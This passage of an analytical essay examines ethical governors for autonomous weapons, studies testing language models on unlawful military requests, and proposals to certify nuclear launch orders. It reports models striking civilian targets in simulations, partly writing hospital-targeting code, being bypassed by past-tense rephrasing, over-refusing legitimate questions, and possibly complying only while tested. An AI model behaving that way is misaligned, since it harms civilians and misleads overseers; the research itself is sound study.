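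The governor's rules, called constraints, either forbid an attack, such as one close to a cultural landmark, or oblige the robot to make one the mission requires, such as one on enemy convoys. Each constraint has a plain description for the operator and a logical formula for the computer. Constraints from the law of war stay the same between missions, and changing them takes "two-key" permission. Others come from the rules of engagement, a commander's instructions on when to use force, and can change with every mission. Arkin and colleagues kept learned models out of the governor so that people could read and correct every rule.

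Suppose there are m forbidding constraints, F₁ to Fₘ, and n obligating constraints, O₁ to Oₙ. Each is either true or false of a proposed attack. The attack passes only if

(not F₁ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ).

The governor blocks an attack if any prohibition is true, however many obligations favor it. If none is true, the governor still blocks the attack unless at least one obligation is true, so a robot with no instructions does not fire. Arkin and colleagues thought permission alone was too weak a basis for killing. Requiring an obligation also makes it easier to assign responsibility, because a person must have written the obligation and an operator must have accepted it.

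An attack that passes this test goes to a collateral damage estimator, which assesses proportionality. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and searches the points from which the robot could release it. It discards any point where the weapon would break a prohibition, estimates the building damage and casualties for each of the rest, and keeps the point with the least harm. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable given the target's "military necessity", a score from 1 to 5 for the target's importance. If the harm is too great, the estimator tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is left, the robot holds its fire.

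The prototype used the following limits, which Arkin's group made up for the demonstration.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 | medium |
| 4 | medium |
| 5 | high |

### The convoy and the taxi

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, its own robot simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is hunting enemy forces inside two "kill zones", areas where its rules of engagement allow it to attack. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. Nobody expects important targets in the area, so the military necessity is set at 2. In the second zone the aircraft finds an enemy convoy, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy target it identifies in these simulations,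 and the governor then checks the proposal.

1. The governor turns sensor and mission data into true statements, for example that the aircraft has identified the target and that the target is inside a kill zone.
2. It compares these statements with the prohibitions. None applies to an attack on the convoy itself.
3. It looks for an obligation and finds one, "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
4. The estimator selects the GBU-12. In the prototype's figures this bomb is 90 percent effective against a small convoy, compared with 20 percent for a Hellfire.
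5. The estimator rejects a release point where the bomb would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition. It also rejects any point where the bomb would damage the apartment building, because a necessity of 2 allows only low collateral damage.
6. It finds a point that spares both buildings, and the governor lets the aircraft attack from there. The people in the taxi may die.

A different necessity score could have changed the outcome. At a score of 1, the estimator would have had to either spare the taxi as well, perhaps by switching to a Hellfire, which has a much smaller blast, or withhold fire. At 5, it would still have chosen the least harmful release point it could find, but it could have allowed heavy damage to the apartment building if there was no better option, since only the hospital was protected at every score.

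### What the governor computes and what it takes as given

The necessity score was one of several answers that the governor received from elsewhere.

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| What kind of target is this? | sensors and recognition software, with a measure of certainty |
| How certain must the identification be? | people, who set a threshold before the mission |
| How important is the target? | people, who set the necessity score |
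| Where are the kill zones and protected sites? | mission data and maps |
| What do the law and the mission forbid or require? | people, who write the constraints |
| How much collateral damage is acceptable at each score? | the designers' table |
| Do any constraints apply to this attack? | the governor |
| Which weapon and release point would do least harm? | the governor, using blast sizes supplied to it |

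The governor mostly performs logic, geometry and search. Much of the difficult legal judgment goes into the information it receives from other sources. A governor could apply the ban on attacking civilians without logical error and still let the robot kill them because recognition software had labeled them as soldiers. Arkin's group openly assumed that accurate recognition would eventually be possible.

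Setting the certainty threshold also involves a legal judgment. If the threshold is 95 percent and the software estimates its own certainty accurately, an identification that only just passes has a one-in-20 chance of being wrong. Under the American manual, whether an attacker may accept that much doubt depends on the circumstances of the attack, but the governor's threshold must be set in advance.

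In the warehouse case, the governor would treat the lawful and unlawful orders alike if the commander set the necessity score and left out the report of families inside. As a partial remedy, Arkin's group planned to connect the governor to the Global Information Grid, a military network that could supply intelligence from other sources. If the report was on that network, the governor might receive it without the commander's help. But the group had not yet chosen a method for weighing such evidence.

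The governor would do better with the prisoner whom the company commander wanted dead. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot's procedure is to reclassify the person as a noncombatant, hold its fire and tell friendly forces to take a prisoner. No necessity score can change that result, but the robot must first recognize the surrender. Like a soldier, the governor is most dependable when the facts that make an attack unlawful are already known.

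### The operator's overrides

A second component, the responsibility advisor, is for the people in charge of the robot. Before a mission, the operator must confirm that he or she has the right training, read experts' opinions on similar past missions, and then inspect each obligating constraint and accept it by ticking a box.

The operator can also overrule the governor during the mission. Communications of the ACM describes two overrides. The negative override stops an attack, and Arkin compares it to a big red button. The positive override lets the operator make the robot fire after the governor has withheld fire. The advisor first explains why fire was withheld, and two people must sign off before the robot can fire. Military lawyers then receive a message so that they can review the attack afterwards. Arkin hoped the prospect of review would discourage illegal attacks.

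A positive override can correct a false refusal, such as one caused by an old map showing a hospital that no longer exists. Arkin and colleagues also had in mind cases, considered by the philosopher of war Michael Walzer, in which a leader breaks the laws of war to prevent an "imminent catastrophe" and accepts the guilt. They wanted the robot always to follow the law and left any such exception to humans.

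In the published descriptions, the override requires only two signatures, with no test of whether a catastrophe is imminent or whether the governor was wrong. So when people override the governor, the final check is again an authorization check, much like the two keys in a missile control center. It establishes who has accepted responsibility for the attack, but not whether the attack is lawful.

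### What the prototype showed

In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) states that the project met all its goals. The group had built prototypes of the governor and the advisor, along with an "ethical adaptor" that used a model of guilt to change a robot's later behavior. The group ran its demonstrations in simulation, and Arkin reports no field test.

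The simulations are good evidence that software can apply written constraints to a proposed attack and stop it in time. They are much weaker evidence that it can judge whether an attack is lawful, because the group wrote both the rules and the scenarios, and the simulated aircraft identified its targets correctly. A few such scenarios cannot show how often a governor would comply with an unlawful order or refuse a lawful one in a real war.

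Arkin did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the design. He told the magazine that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback". His 2014 slides, published by NDIA, a defense industry association, list the military's reasons for wanting robots, such as needing fewer soldiers and losing fewer of them. He noted that reducing ethical violations "does not yet appear anywhere" among these reasons. By then he was adapting the architecture for robots that help people with Parkinson's disease.

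### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

Peter Asaro, vice-chair of a group that campaigns for a treaty against "killer robots", told the military newspaper Stars and Stripes (2016) that soldiers must consider whether force is justified and proportionate to a threat. He doubted that people could give this role to a machine. He was talking about robots that learn from examples, whereas the governor follows rules that people wrote. His objection applies only partly to the governor, because people still make many of the judgments. But they make them as scores and thresholds, before they know the facts of the attack.

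In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin concedes much of this. He lists target recognition and the translation of law into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems" still to solve. He replies that a robot only has to break the law less often than human soldiers do, and he is convinced that robots can eventually manage that.

Several of Arkin's reasons concern the pressures of combat. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It also need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which Arkin cites as a likely factor when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Other reasons concern information. Robots may come to have better sensors, and they could combine data from more sources than a person can.

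For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relies on a 2006 report by the U.S. Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging property. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

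These figures are good evidence that the human standard is low and that a machine without anger would avoid some common abuses. But a soldier who kicks a civilian is doing something obviously wrong, not misjudging a difficult question. The figures don't measure how often commanders misjudge proportionality or mistake civilians for fighters. Nobody has a comparable error rate for robots either, so Arkin's claim remains a prediction. A mistaken constraint or badly chosen threshold would also affect every robot that used it, whereas one soldier's rage usually affects only the people near him.

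Even a robot that obeyed every prohibition might act differently from a humane soldier. In a discussion of the choice not to use force, the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI points out that many of the rules of war permit an attack without requiring it. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could comply strictly with the law's rules and still conflict with its humanitarian ethos.

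Arkin's obligating constraints narrow this gap, since permission alone is not enough for the robot to fire. But once an obligation applies, the governor cannot withhold fire out of mercy. In another simulation, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because its rules treat a cemetery as a cultural landmark. That rule would not have protected the soldiers if they had held the funeral in an open field inside the kill zone, although a human pilot might still have chosen to wait.

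### Whether a machine should refuse a person

In an online survey for Arkin's project, 59 percent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s who liked robots, so the result is a poor guide to wider opinion. Sixty-nine percent of respondents thought robots would make it easier to start wars.

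Arkin's governor checks attacks that the robot's own software proposes, but Grimal and Pollard propose a machine that would also examine the person giving the order. It would consist of several systems that each make a single determination, including one that detects human flaws behind a decision, such as a desire for revenge or self-preservation. They argue that the machine should reject an order that shows signs of human error even if it complies with the law of war. The rule itself would lead the machine to refuse some lawful strikes, since an attack on a legitimate target can be lawful even if the commander also wants revenge.

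Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot who raises the nose too far. The comparison is helpful but too favorable to the proposal. Instruments can measure the critical angle beyond which an aircraft stalls, but none measures whether civilian deaths would be excessive. Anti-stall systems can also fail badly. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. They are writing about future machines advanced enough to count at first sight as "conscious". They expect commanders to have a legal duty to use these machines as a precaution and to respect their refusals.

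In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) questions the idea that such refusals help people obey the law, arguing that preventing a person from breaking the law is different from enabling that person to comply with it. Compliance links a person's intention to what the law requires, and a refusal by the machine breaks that link. The person has then neither followed the law nor broken it but has done "some third thing". The more closely designers tie refusal to legal rules, the more the person loses the capacity to comply, which in his view makes it harder to meet the standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully. He acknowledges the appeal of the idea that refusals help. Chatbots already decline to explain how to make mustard gas, and Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able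 to refuse would be less troubling.

Holland Michel accepts that the practical results might be the same as if the person had complied with the law, and for the families in the warehouse those results matter most. His argument is also weak in the case of a commander who knows about the families and orders the strike anyway. She had every chance to follow the law and chose not to, and withholding fire only stops the strike.

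The argument is more persuasive for a commander who has no report and doesn't look for one because she expects the machine to refuse if anything is wrong. Her duty to take precautions requires her to find out what she feasibly can. If the machine holds fire, the families survive because of the software, not because she took any care. If it fires because its data are incomplete, nobody has made the judgment that the law requires of her.

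Arkin's design preserves more of the operator's agency than Grimal and Pollard's, because the operator accepts each obligation in advance, learns why the robot is refusing and can overrule it. The power to overrule the robot also lets the operator break the law. A commander who knew about the families could still attack the warehouse by getting a second person to sign, and the lawyers would receive their message only after the attack.

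## Language models tested on unlawful military requests

Arkin's governor could apply only the rules that people had written for it in advance. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and reply to an order in ordinary words, even one that nobody foresaw. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers published two experiments in 2025 on how such models handle the law of war. Most models in one experiment refused over 90 percent of unlawful requests, but every model in the other chose to attack civilian targets.

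### Requests that openly break the law

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests that openly broke humanitarian law, based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's collection of customary law. One asks which tactics would best terrorize a population into submission, and another asks how to disguise fighters as civilians. The researchers sent each request to eight language models as a single message, with no follow-up. Three language models then voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand.

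| Model | Refused | Not refused, out of 322 | Refused with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 0 | 24.5% |
| o3-mini | 99.1% | 3 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 4 | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 4 | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 16 | 56.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 21 | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 22 | 35.4% |
| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 36 | 70.5% |

Explanations matter because a commander who gets only "I can't help with that" cannot tell a legal objection from a software fault. Mavi and colleagues also tested the models with a standing instruction that listed acts prohibited by humanitarian and human rights law. Six of the eight models then refused at least 86 percent of the prompts and explained why. Mistral Large did so for 93 percent, more than its earlier rate of refusals with or without explanations, so the instruction also made it refuse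 more often.

The prompts were deliberately simple. No extra fact could make it lawful to terrorize a population, so a request to do so resembles the manifestly unlawful orders that a soldier must refuse immediately. Some models did worse when the unlawful purpose was part of a technical task. One prompt asked for a program that would find hospitals and then call a function to launch a missile from a drone. The models objected, but some still supplied part of the code.

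The scoring also mixes knowledge of the law with willingness to refuse. When asked whether prisoners could be flogged as a deterrent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that this was not permitted and explained why. Mavi and colleagues treat the reply as a refusal, but it is also a correct answer to a legal question.

A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so a fair test also needs lawful requests. Mavi and colleagues wrote lawful counterparts to their prompts, such as asking how troops can clearly distinguish themselves from civilians, but they report results on these benign prompts for only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the standing instruction, it refused every unlawful prompt but answered only 65.5 percent of the benign ones. With the instruction, it answered 94.4 percent of the benign prompts.

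### What a 98 percent refusal rate means

A model that refuses 98 percent of unlawful requests complies with 20 in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would comply with about 12 and Mistral Large with about 112.

The surety limit for a nuclear weapon in an accident is one in a million. A 2 percent failure rate is 20,000 times as high, but the ratio means little because the limit is a requirement and the failure rate is a test result. Engineers defend their designs with physical arguments that also cover accidents nobody has listed. The failure rate is an average over prompts that a group of researchers wrote, and a harder set would probably raise it.

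Even a perfect score on 322 prompts is limited evidence. If the prompts were a random sample of the unlawful requests a model would receive in use, a model that wrongly complied with nine in every 1,000 such requests would still refuse all 322 about one time in 20.

Unlike a fire or a short circuit, a person whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each version had an independent 2 percent chance of success, 35 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, and a person who learned from each refusal might need fewer. Mavi and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful question in the past tense bypassed the safeguards of several models.

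Nuclear engineers designed the stronglink to allow only one try and coded locks to shut out a user after too many wrong codes. A similar limit on attempts would be harder to enforce on a language model, because the system would have to recognize a reworded order as the same order.

### Ninety simulated crises

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied what models choose when nobody asks them to break the law. Each simulation had six fictional countries in an air conflict, all run by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, then received a summary of the others' actions.

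Half of the options on the menu were strikes. Five were on military targets and five on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power facilities, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models and counted a breach if any country struck a civilian target at any point.

| Model | Simulations with a breach | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
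|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The breach rate is the share of simulations that included at least one civilian strike, and each simulation could contain up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions. Llama 3.1's average of 3.47 civilian strikes is about 1.4 percent of that maximum, and Gemini 2.5's average is about 0.4 percent. The breach rates therefore look much worse than the rates per action, but even a single strike on a hospital can do serious harm.

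The strikes were also concentrated in certain simulations. Based on its average, Gemini 2.5 made 27 civilian strikes in total, all in five of its 30 simulations. Llama 3.1 made about 104, spread over 20 simulations. Both models averaged about five civilian strikes in the simulations that had any.

The expected harm grew as the crises went on. Drinkall assigned each dual-use or civilian strike a death toll based on past conflicts, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. These tolls are rough and useful mainly for comparison. The average toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test limited to one message would not have shown this increase.

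The design probably encouraged some of this behavior. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu with 15 strikes out of 30 options may have made the models more aggressive. The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether officers with the same menu would have done better. Llama 3.1 was clearly more likely to commit a breach than the other two models, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance. Moving the crisis between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made no clear difference to the number of civilian strikes.

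### Why the results differ

Both experiments included GPT-4o. It refused nearly 99 percent of the openly unlawful prompts but chose civilian strikes in about a third of its simulations. Part of the gap arises because a simulation gives a model many more chances to fail than a single prompt does.

Much of the rest probably comes from the difference between the tasks. In the refusal test, the prompt states the violation, and the model only has to recognize it and decline. In the simulation, nobody gives the model an order. It plays a country in a worsening conflict, and a strike on a hospital is one of its options. To avoid that strike, the model has to apply the law to its own plan while pursuing the country's aims.

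Neither experiment isolates the cause. A cleaner test would give one model the same hospital strike twice, once as a direct order and once as a menu option late in a crisis. Drinkall, who discusses the earlier experiment, thinks that refusing explicit violations helps but may not be enough, because real conflicts also involve less obvious cases.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a different problem, "performative compliance". An AI system might learn to act lawfully during tests and stop when oversight weakens. If so, even a long and realistic simulation could overstate how reliably the system follows the law.

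### Tests from 2026

Newer models have replaced all those in the two experiments. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Each model had to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, which three language models used to score the answers.

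| Model | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |

Even a model with the best score would violate about 80 of every 1,000 legal constraints, four times the failure rate of a model that refuses 98 percent of requests for open violations. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent, and a model can identify it only by weighing harm against military advantage. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied with only 31 to 38.5 percent of the constraints. Compressing one of them to save memory cut its score from 31 to 7.5 percent.

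Models that noticed more of the legal constraints also violated fewer of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models usually violate a constraint because they overlook it, not because they notice and ignore it. That is plausible, but the larger models did better on both measures, so general ability could explain much of the pattern.

Refusals were a poor indicator of legal judgment in this test. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but respected fewer constraints when it answered. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet region. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to company policies on sensitive subjects. If they are right, the models recognized the conflict even without the names, which weakens the claim that the scenarios tested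 reasoning rather than memory.

The scores are uncertain because GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as judges as well as test subjects. The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro are especially uncertain because Li and colleagues date their tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released that model.

Two other tests from 2026 used legitimate questions, so they check for false refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models, most of them small or older, 519 multiple-choice questions on American military rules. Six models refused between 0.4 and 1.7 percent of the questions, and the others refused none. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals. The best models answered about 95 percent correctly, but many questions test knowledge of a rule more than its application. One describes a strike that will probably kill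 15 civilians and asks for the main legal constraint. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, so the model doesn't have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found far more refusals. The 31 public models they tested refused between 26 and 98 percent of 221 questions written by U.S. Army veterans. GPT-5 Mini refused 95 percent of these questions but none of the multiple-choice ones. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Johns and colleagues had screened theirs to avoid violence. FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company develops military models, asked the veterans for realistic questions that a model might consider unsafe.

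Some of those refusals may have been sensible. A public chatbot usually cannot determine whether a question about terrorist tactics comes from a soldier or a terrorist. A military system with an authorization check would have more information about its user and could safely answer more questions.

None of these tests includes a pair like the two warehouse orders, which are identical except for a report that makes one strike unlawful. A model should refuse only the order that comes with the report. Testing a model on many such pairs would measure both wrongful compliance and false refusal, and would show whether the model was responding to the legal facts or to alarming words.

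Even that test would leave out the people who use the model. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that a model with acceptable scores on fixed questions may behave very differently in a hurried targeting operation, where officers may rely too heavily on its answers. They want states to test the whole system, including the operators, the data and the speed of decisions. They also say that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover the law of war.

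### Amodei's argument and the Pentagon's reply

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, clashed with the Department of Defense over military use of its models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted AI systems to be available for "any lawful use", according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026).

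Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has based part of his case on soldiers' ability to refuse orders. The website gentic.news quotes him on "an army of 10 million drones instead of 10 million human soldiers" and paraphrases him as saying that human soldiers, unlike drones, can refuse illegal orders. In Anthropic's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he makes a more limited argument, that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but today's AI is too unreliable for them. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei also called on Congress to set formal limits.

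Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fortune, 2026). Defense officials also argued that military operations take place in grey zones, where a company's restrictions could interfere with a mission. After the talks failed, President Trump banned Anthropic from government agencies and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that would stop other contractors from using its AI for military work (Fortune, 2026).

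The Pentagon reasonably argues that a supplier should not decide which military operations may go ahead. But "any lawful use" protects against unlawful orders only if someone judges lawfulness well, and under that wording the government's own lawyers would mainly make that judgment. Those lawyers had disagreed about the boat strikes only months earlier.

The experiments support Amodei only in part. Models can refuse openly unlawful requests, often very consistently, though Mistral Large failed to refuse about 11 percent of those that Mavi and colleagues wrote. Models do worse when they have to notice a legal problem for themselves, but none of these tests compares them with soldiers.

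Amodei's comparison is stronger as an argument about the number of separate decisions. Among ten million soldiers, some may refuse an order that others obey, as Dursi and Maples did at My Lai. Ten million drones running the same model would tend to make the same mistake. Whoever controls a model's training can also change what it refuses, as the work of FitzGerald and colleagues illustrates.

Shoker and Dorsey object that the debate over fully autonomous weapons distracts from AI that already helps people choose targets. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to approve a target from a list of 37,000. Those soldiers could still refuse an unlawful strike, but they had little time to tell whether it was unlawful.

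## Proposals to make an official certify that an order is lawful

Language models often miss legal problems that nobody points out to them, and soldiers may lack the facts or the time to find such problems. Another approach is to have a named official judge each order's legality. Nobody may carry out an order without a legality certificate, which is that official's signed statement that the order is lawful.

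### Two signatures before a nuclear first strike

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017), a widely discussed proposal, would require two certifications before the United States used nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense or a designee would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it definitely came from the president. The attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. Neither requirement would apply under conditions of enemy attack. The proposal drew on the discussions of a study group at Columbia University and appeared in November 2017, the same week that General Kehler told senators he did not know what would happen if he questioned a president's nuclear order.

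The defense secretary's certificate would add another authorization check, while the attorney general's would be a legality judgment. Current law does not require anyone to certify before a launch that the order is lawful.

Betts and Waxman want to prevent officers from carrying out an order that the president gave without proper thought, and from refusing one because they doubt that it is authentic or object to it morally. They think a refusal would badly damage civilian control of the military, even though many people would welcome it. They also consider disobedience unreliable, since officers might comply. If the law required a certificate, an officer who held back an uncertified order would be following the law instead of defying the president. The signatures on the certificate would also make it harder for a hacker or an unhinged military aide to send a false order.

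The proposal does not define "legal". In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, described a version in which the attorney general would certify that a strike was proportional and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would suffice. That list omits whether the president needs congressional approval to start the war. Betts and Waxman would leave that question to the attorney general too, so that Congress would not have to settle it by statute.

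Jonas and McWhorter (2023), in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, object that the attorney general is not involved enough in daily military matters to certify an order. They would require the vice president and the defense secretary to approve a first strike and would make legal advice from the Pentagon's lawyers optional. Their objection is persuasive for proportionality, which requires military knowledge, but less so for the president's constitutional powers, on which the Justice Department regularly gives advice. It would be better to have a military lawyer certify proportionality and the attorney general certify constitutional authority.

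### Delay and the exception for enemy attack

Certification takes time, and a slower launch process might weaken deterrence. Betts and Waxman reply that a president responding to an attack would not need the certificates. Knight-Boyle points out that someone would still have to decide whether "conditions of enemy attack" existed, and that a dispute about this could cause the delay the exception is supposed to avoid. She also quotes McKeon, who answered "I think hard cases make bad law" when a senator asked whether any policy could limit the president's authority without weakening deterrence.

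Representative Scott Peters and two colleagues tried to settle the matter with definitions. Their bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would forbid spending on a first strike unless the defense secretary had certified to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal". The secretary would have to do so no more than seven days before the strike. No certificate would be necessary in three cases:

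- Congress has declared war
- the strike responds to a nuclear detonation on American or allied territory
- early warning systems have detected a missile on course to hit the United States or an ally

These conditions are easier to check than "enemy attack", but they are a poorer guide to whether a strike is lawful. The bill does not require the detected missile to be nuclear, so, read literally, one conventional missile heading for a NATO country would waive the certificate requirement. A declaration of war would also waive it, although the law still protects civilians in a declared war. And a certificate could be six days old at launch, when the military advantage that justified the strike might have disappeared.

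An attack that has not yet begun is harder to define. In *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, Rudesill (2021) drafted a law that treats a nuclear attack as imminent if it is "reasonably possible within the next 72 hours", judged by the enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities. If the president and his advisers reasonably disagreed, his view would prevail. This would avoid deadlock, but it would give the president the most freedom in a tense crisis, the situation that worried Greg Weaver most.

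### Officials the president can dismiss

The president chooses and can dismiss both the defense secretary and the attorney general, so Knight-Boyle doubts that the defense secretary would be much of a check. Jonas and McWhorter reply that senior officials faced with such devastation are less likely to be "yes-men". This may well be true of most of them, but it depends on the officeholder's character.

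Rudesill proposes that if the president removed an official who had a role under his draft law, the next in command in the same organization would take over that role, so the president could not bring in a compliant outsider. He expects a series of firings and resignations to slow an impulsive president and alert others in government, but does not claim that it would stop a committed one.

An official's refusal to certify an order might delay it only briefly, as an episode from the Watergate scandal suggests. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the president. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening.

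Requiring a certificate would weaken the president's position, because an order that now goes ahead unless someone objects would instead fail unless someone was willing to sign a statement that it was legal.

Congress could instead choose officials whom the president cannot dismiss. Jonas and McWhorter describe a proposal under which the vice president and the speaker of the House would both have to agree that the order was valid and legal. They support a role for the vice president but not for the speaker, because party conflict could lead to deadlock or leaks and because they believe the speaker's involvement would violate the separation of powers.

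### The commander in chief's powers

Opponents also argue that such a law would interfere with the president's powers as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle objects that unelected officials would in practice have a veto. Betts and Waxman answer that certification would help ensure that officers carry out the president's commands properly. This is a good answer for the certificate of validity, because confirming that an order came from the president does not limit his powers. It is weaker for the certificate of legality, because an attorney general who refused to sign would block an order the president had actually given.

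A better defense is that the president has no authority to order an unlawful strike, so refusing to certify one takes no power from him. But if the attorney general refused to certify a lawful strike, the president would lose a power that the Constitution gives him.

Rudesill's draft law would require the attorney general and the secretaries of state and defense each to report to Congress, at about the same time as the president, on how the strike complied with the law. These officials would have no veto, and the strike could go ahead without their reports, but an official who could not honestly write one would have a strong reason to resist. Rudesill modeled the draft on the statutes that regulate covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance. Those statutes show that Congress can make rules for secret presidential decisions, but presidents have not always followed them. Rudesill notes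 that President George W. Bush ordered surveillance outside the surveillance statute after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

Betts and Waxman prefer that the executive branch adopt certification itself. That would avoid a dispute with Congress, but a president could waive a rule that rested only on presidential authority. Jonas and McWhorter ultimately want a constitutional amendment, with legislation in the meantime.

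### What a machine can verify

Betts and Waxman describe a procedure for officials, but engineers could also build a weapon that stays locked until it receives the certificate. The certificate would probably carry a digital signature. A computer would use the official's secret key to calculate the signature from the exact text of the order and the certificate. The weapon would hold a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. Changing even one digit of the target's coordinates after signing would make the signature invalid.

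The weapon would then check four things:

1. The signature matches this order.
2. The key belongs to an official whom the law names.
3. The certificate has not expired.
4. Nobody has revoked the key.

These proposals all rely on the same kind of authorization check that a weapon or launch crew already makes with other codes. They move the legality judgment to another person, the official, without automating it, because the machine only confirms that the official signed.

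Making the official's signature harder to forge would do little to prevent unlawful strikes. Suppose an intruder has a one-in-a-billion chance of forging the signature, and the official wrongly certifies one unlawful order in 20. The chance that an unlawful order gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000000001, or about 5 percent. If the signature were a thousand times harder to forge, the chance would still be about 5 percent.

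A certificate could still help to distinguish the two warehouse orders if a legal adviser who can see the commander's intelligence has to sign each one. If the file contains the report of families inside, the adviser refuses to sign and the launcher does not fire. But if the commander withholds the report, the adviser may sign both orders. Having intelligence staff send the file directly to the adviser would help more than improving the code.

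The exception for enemy attack would be difficult to build into a lock, because someone would have to tell the machine that an attack was under way. If the president could do so alone, he could avoid certification by falsely reporting an attack. If another official had to confirm the attack, that official's absence could prevent retaliation.

An honest and well-informed official can also be wrong. The Justice Department approved the boat strikes, but government lawyers disagreed about whether they were legal. Under Betts and Waxman's proposal, the attorney general, who heads that department, would certify that a nuclear strike was lawful. The certificate might also discourage later objections, since an officer would find it much harder to refuse an order that the attorney general had declared legal.

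### Casualty thresholds

Armed forces already use numerical thresholds to decide who must approve some conventional strikes. In collateral damage estimation, planners estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to kill, based on the weapon's effects, the surrounding buildings and the people they expect to be there. If the estimate is above the threshold, the strike needs approval at a higher level.

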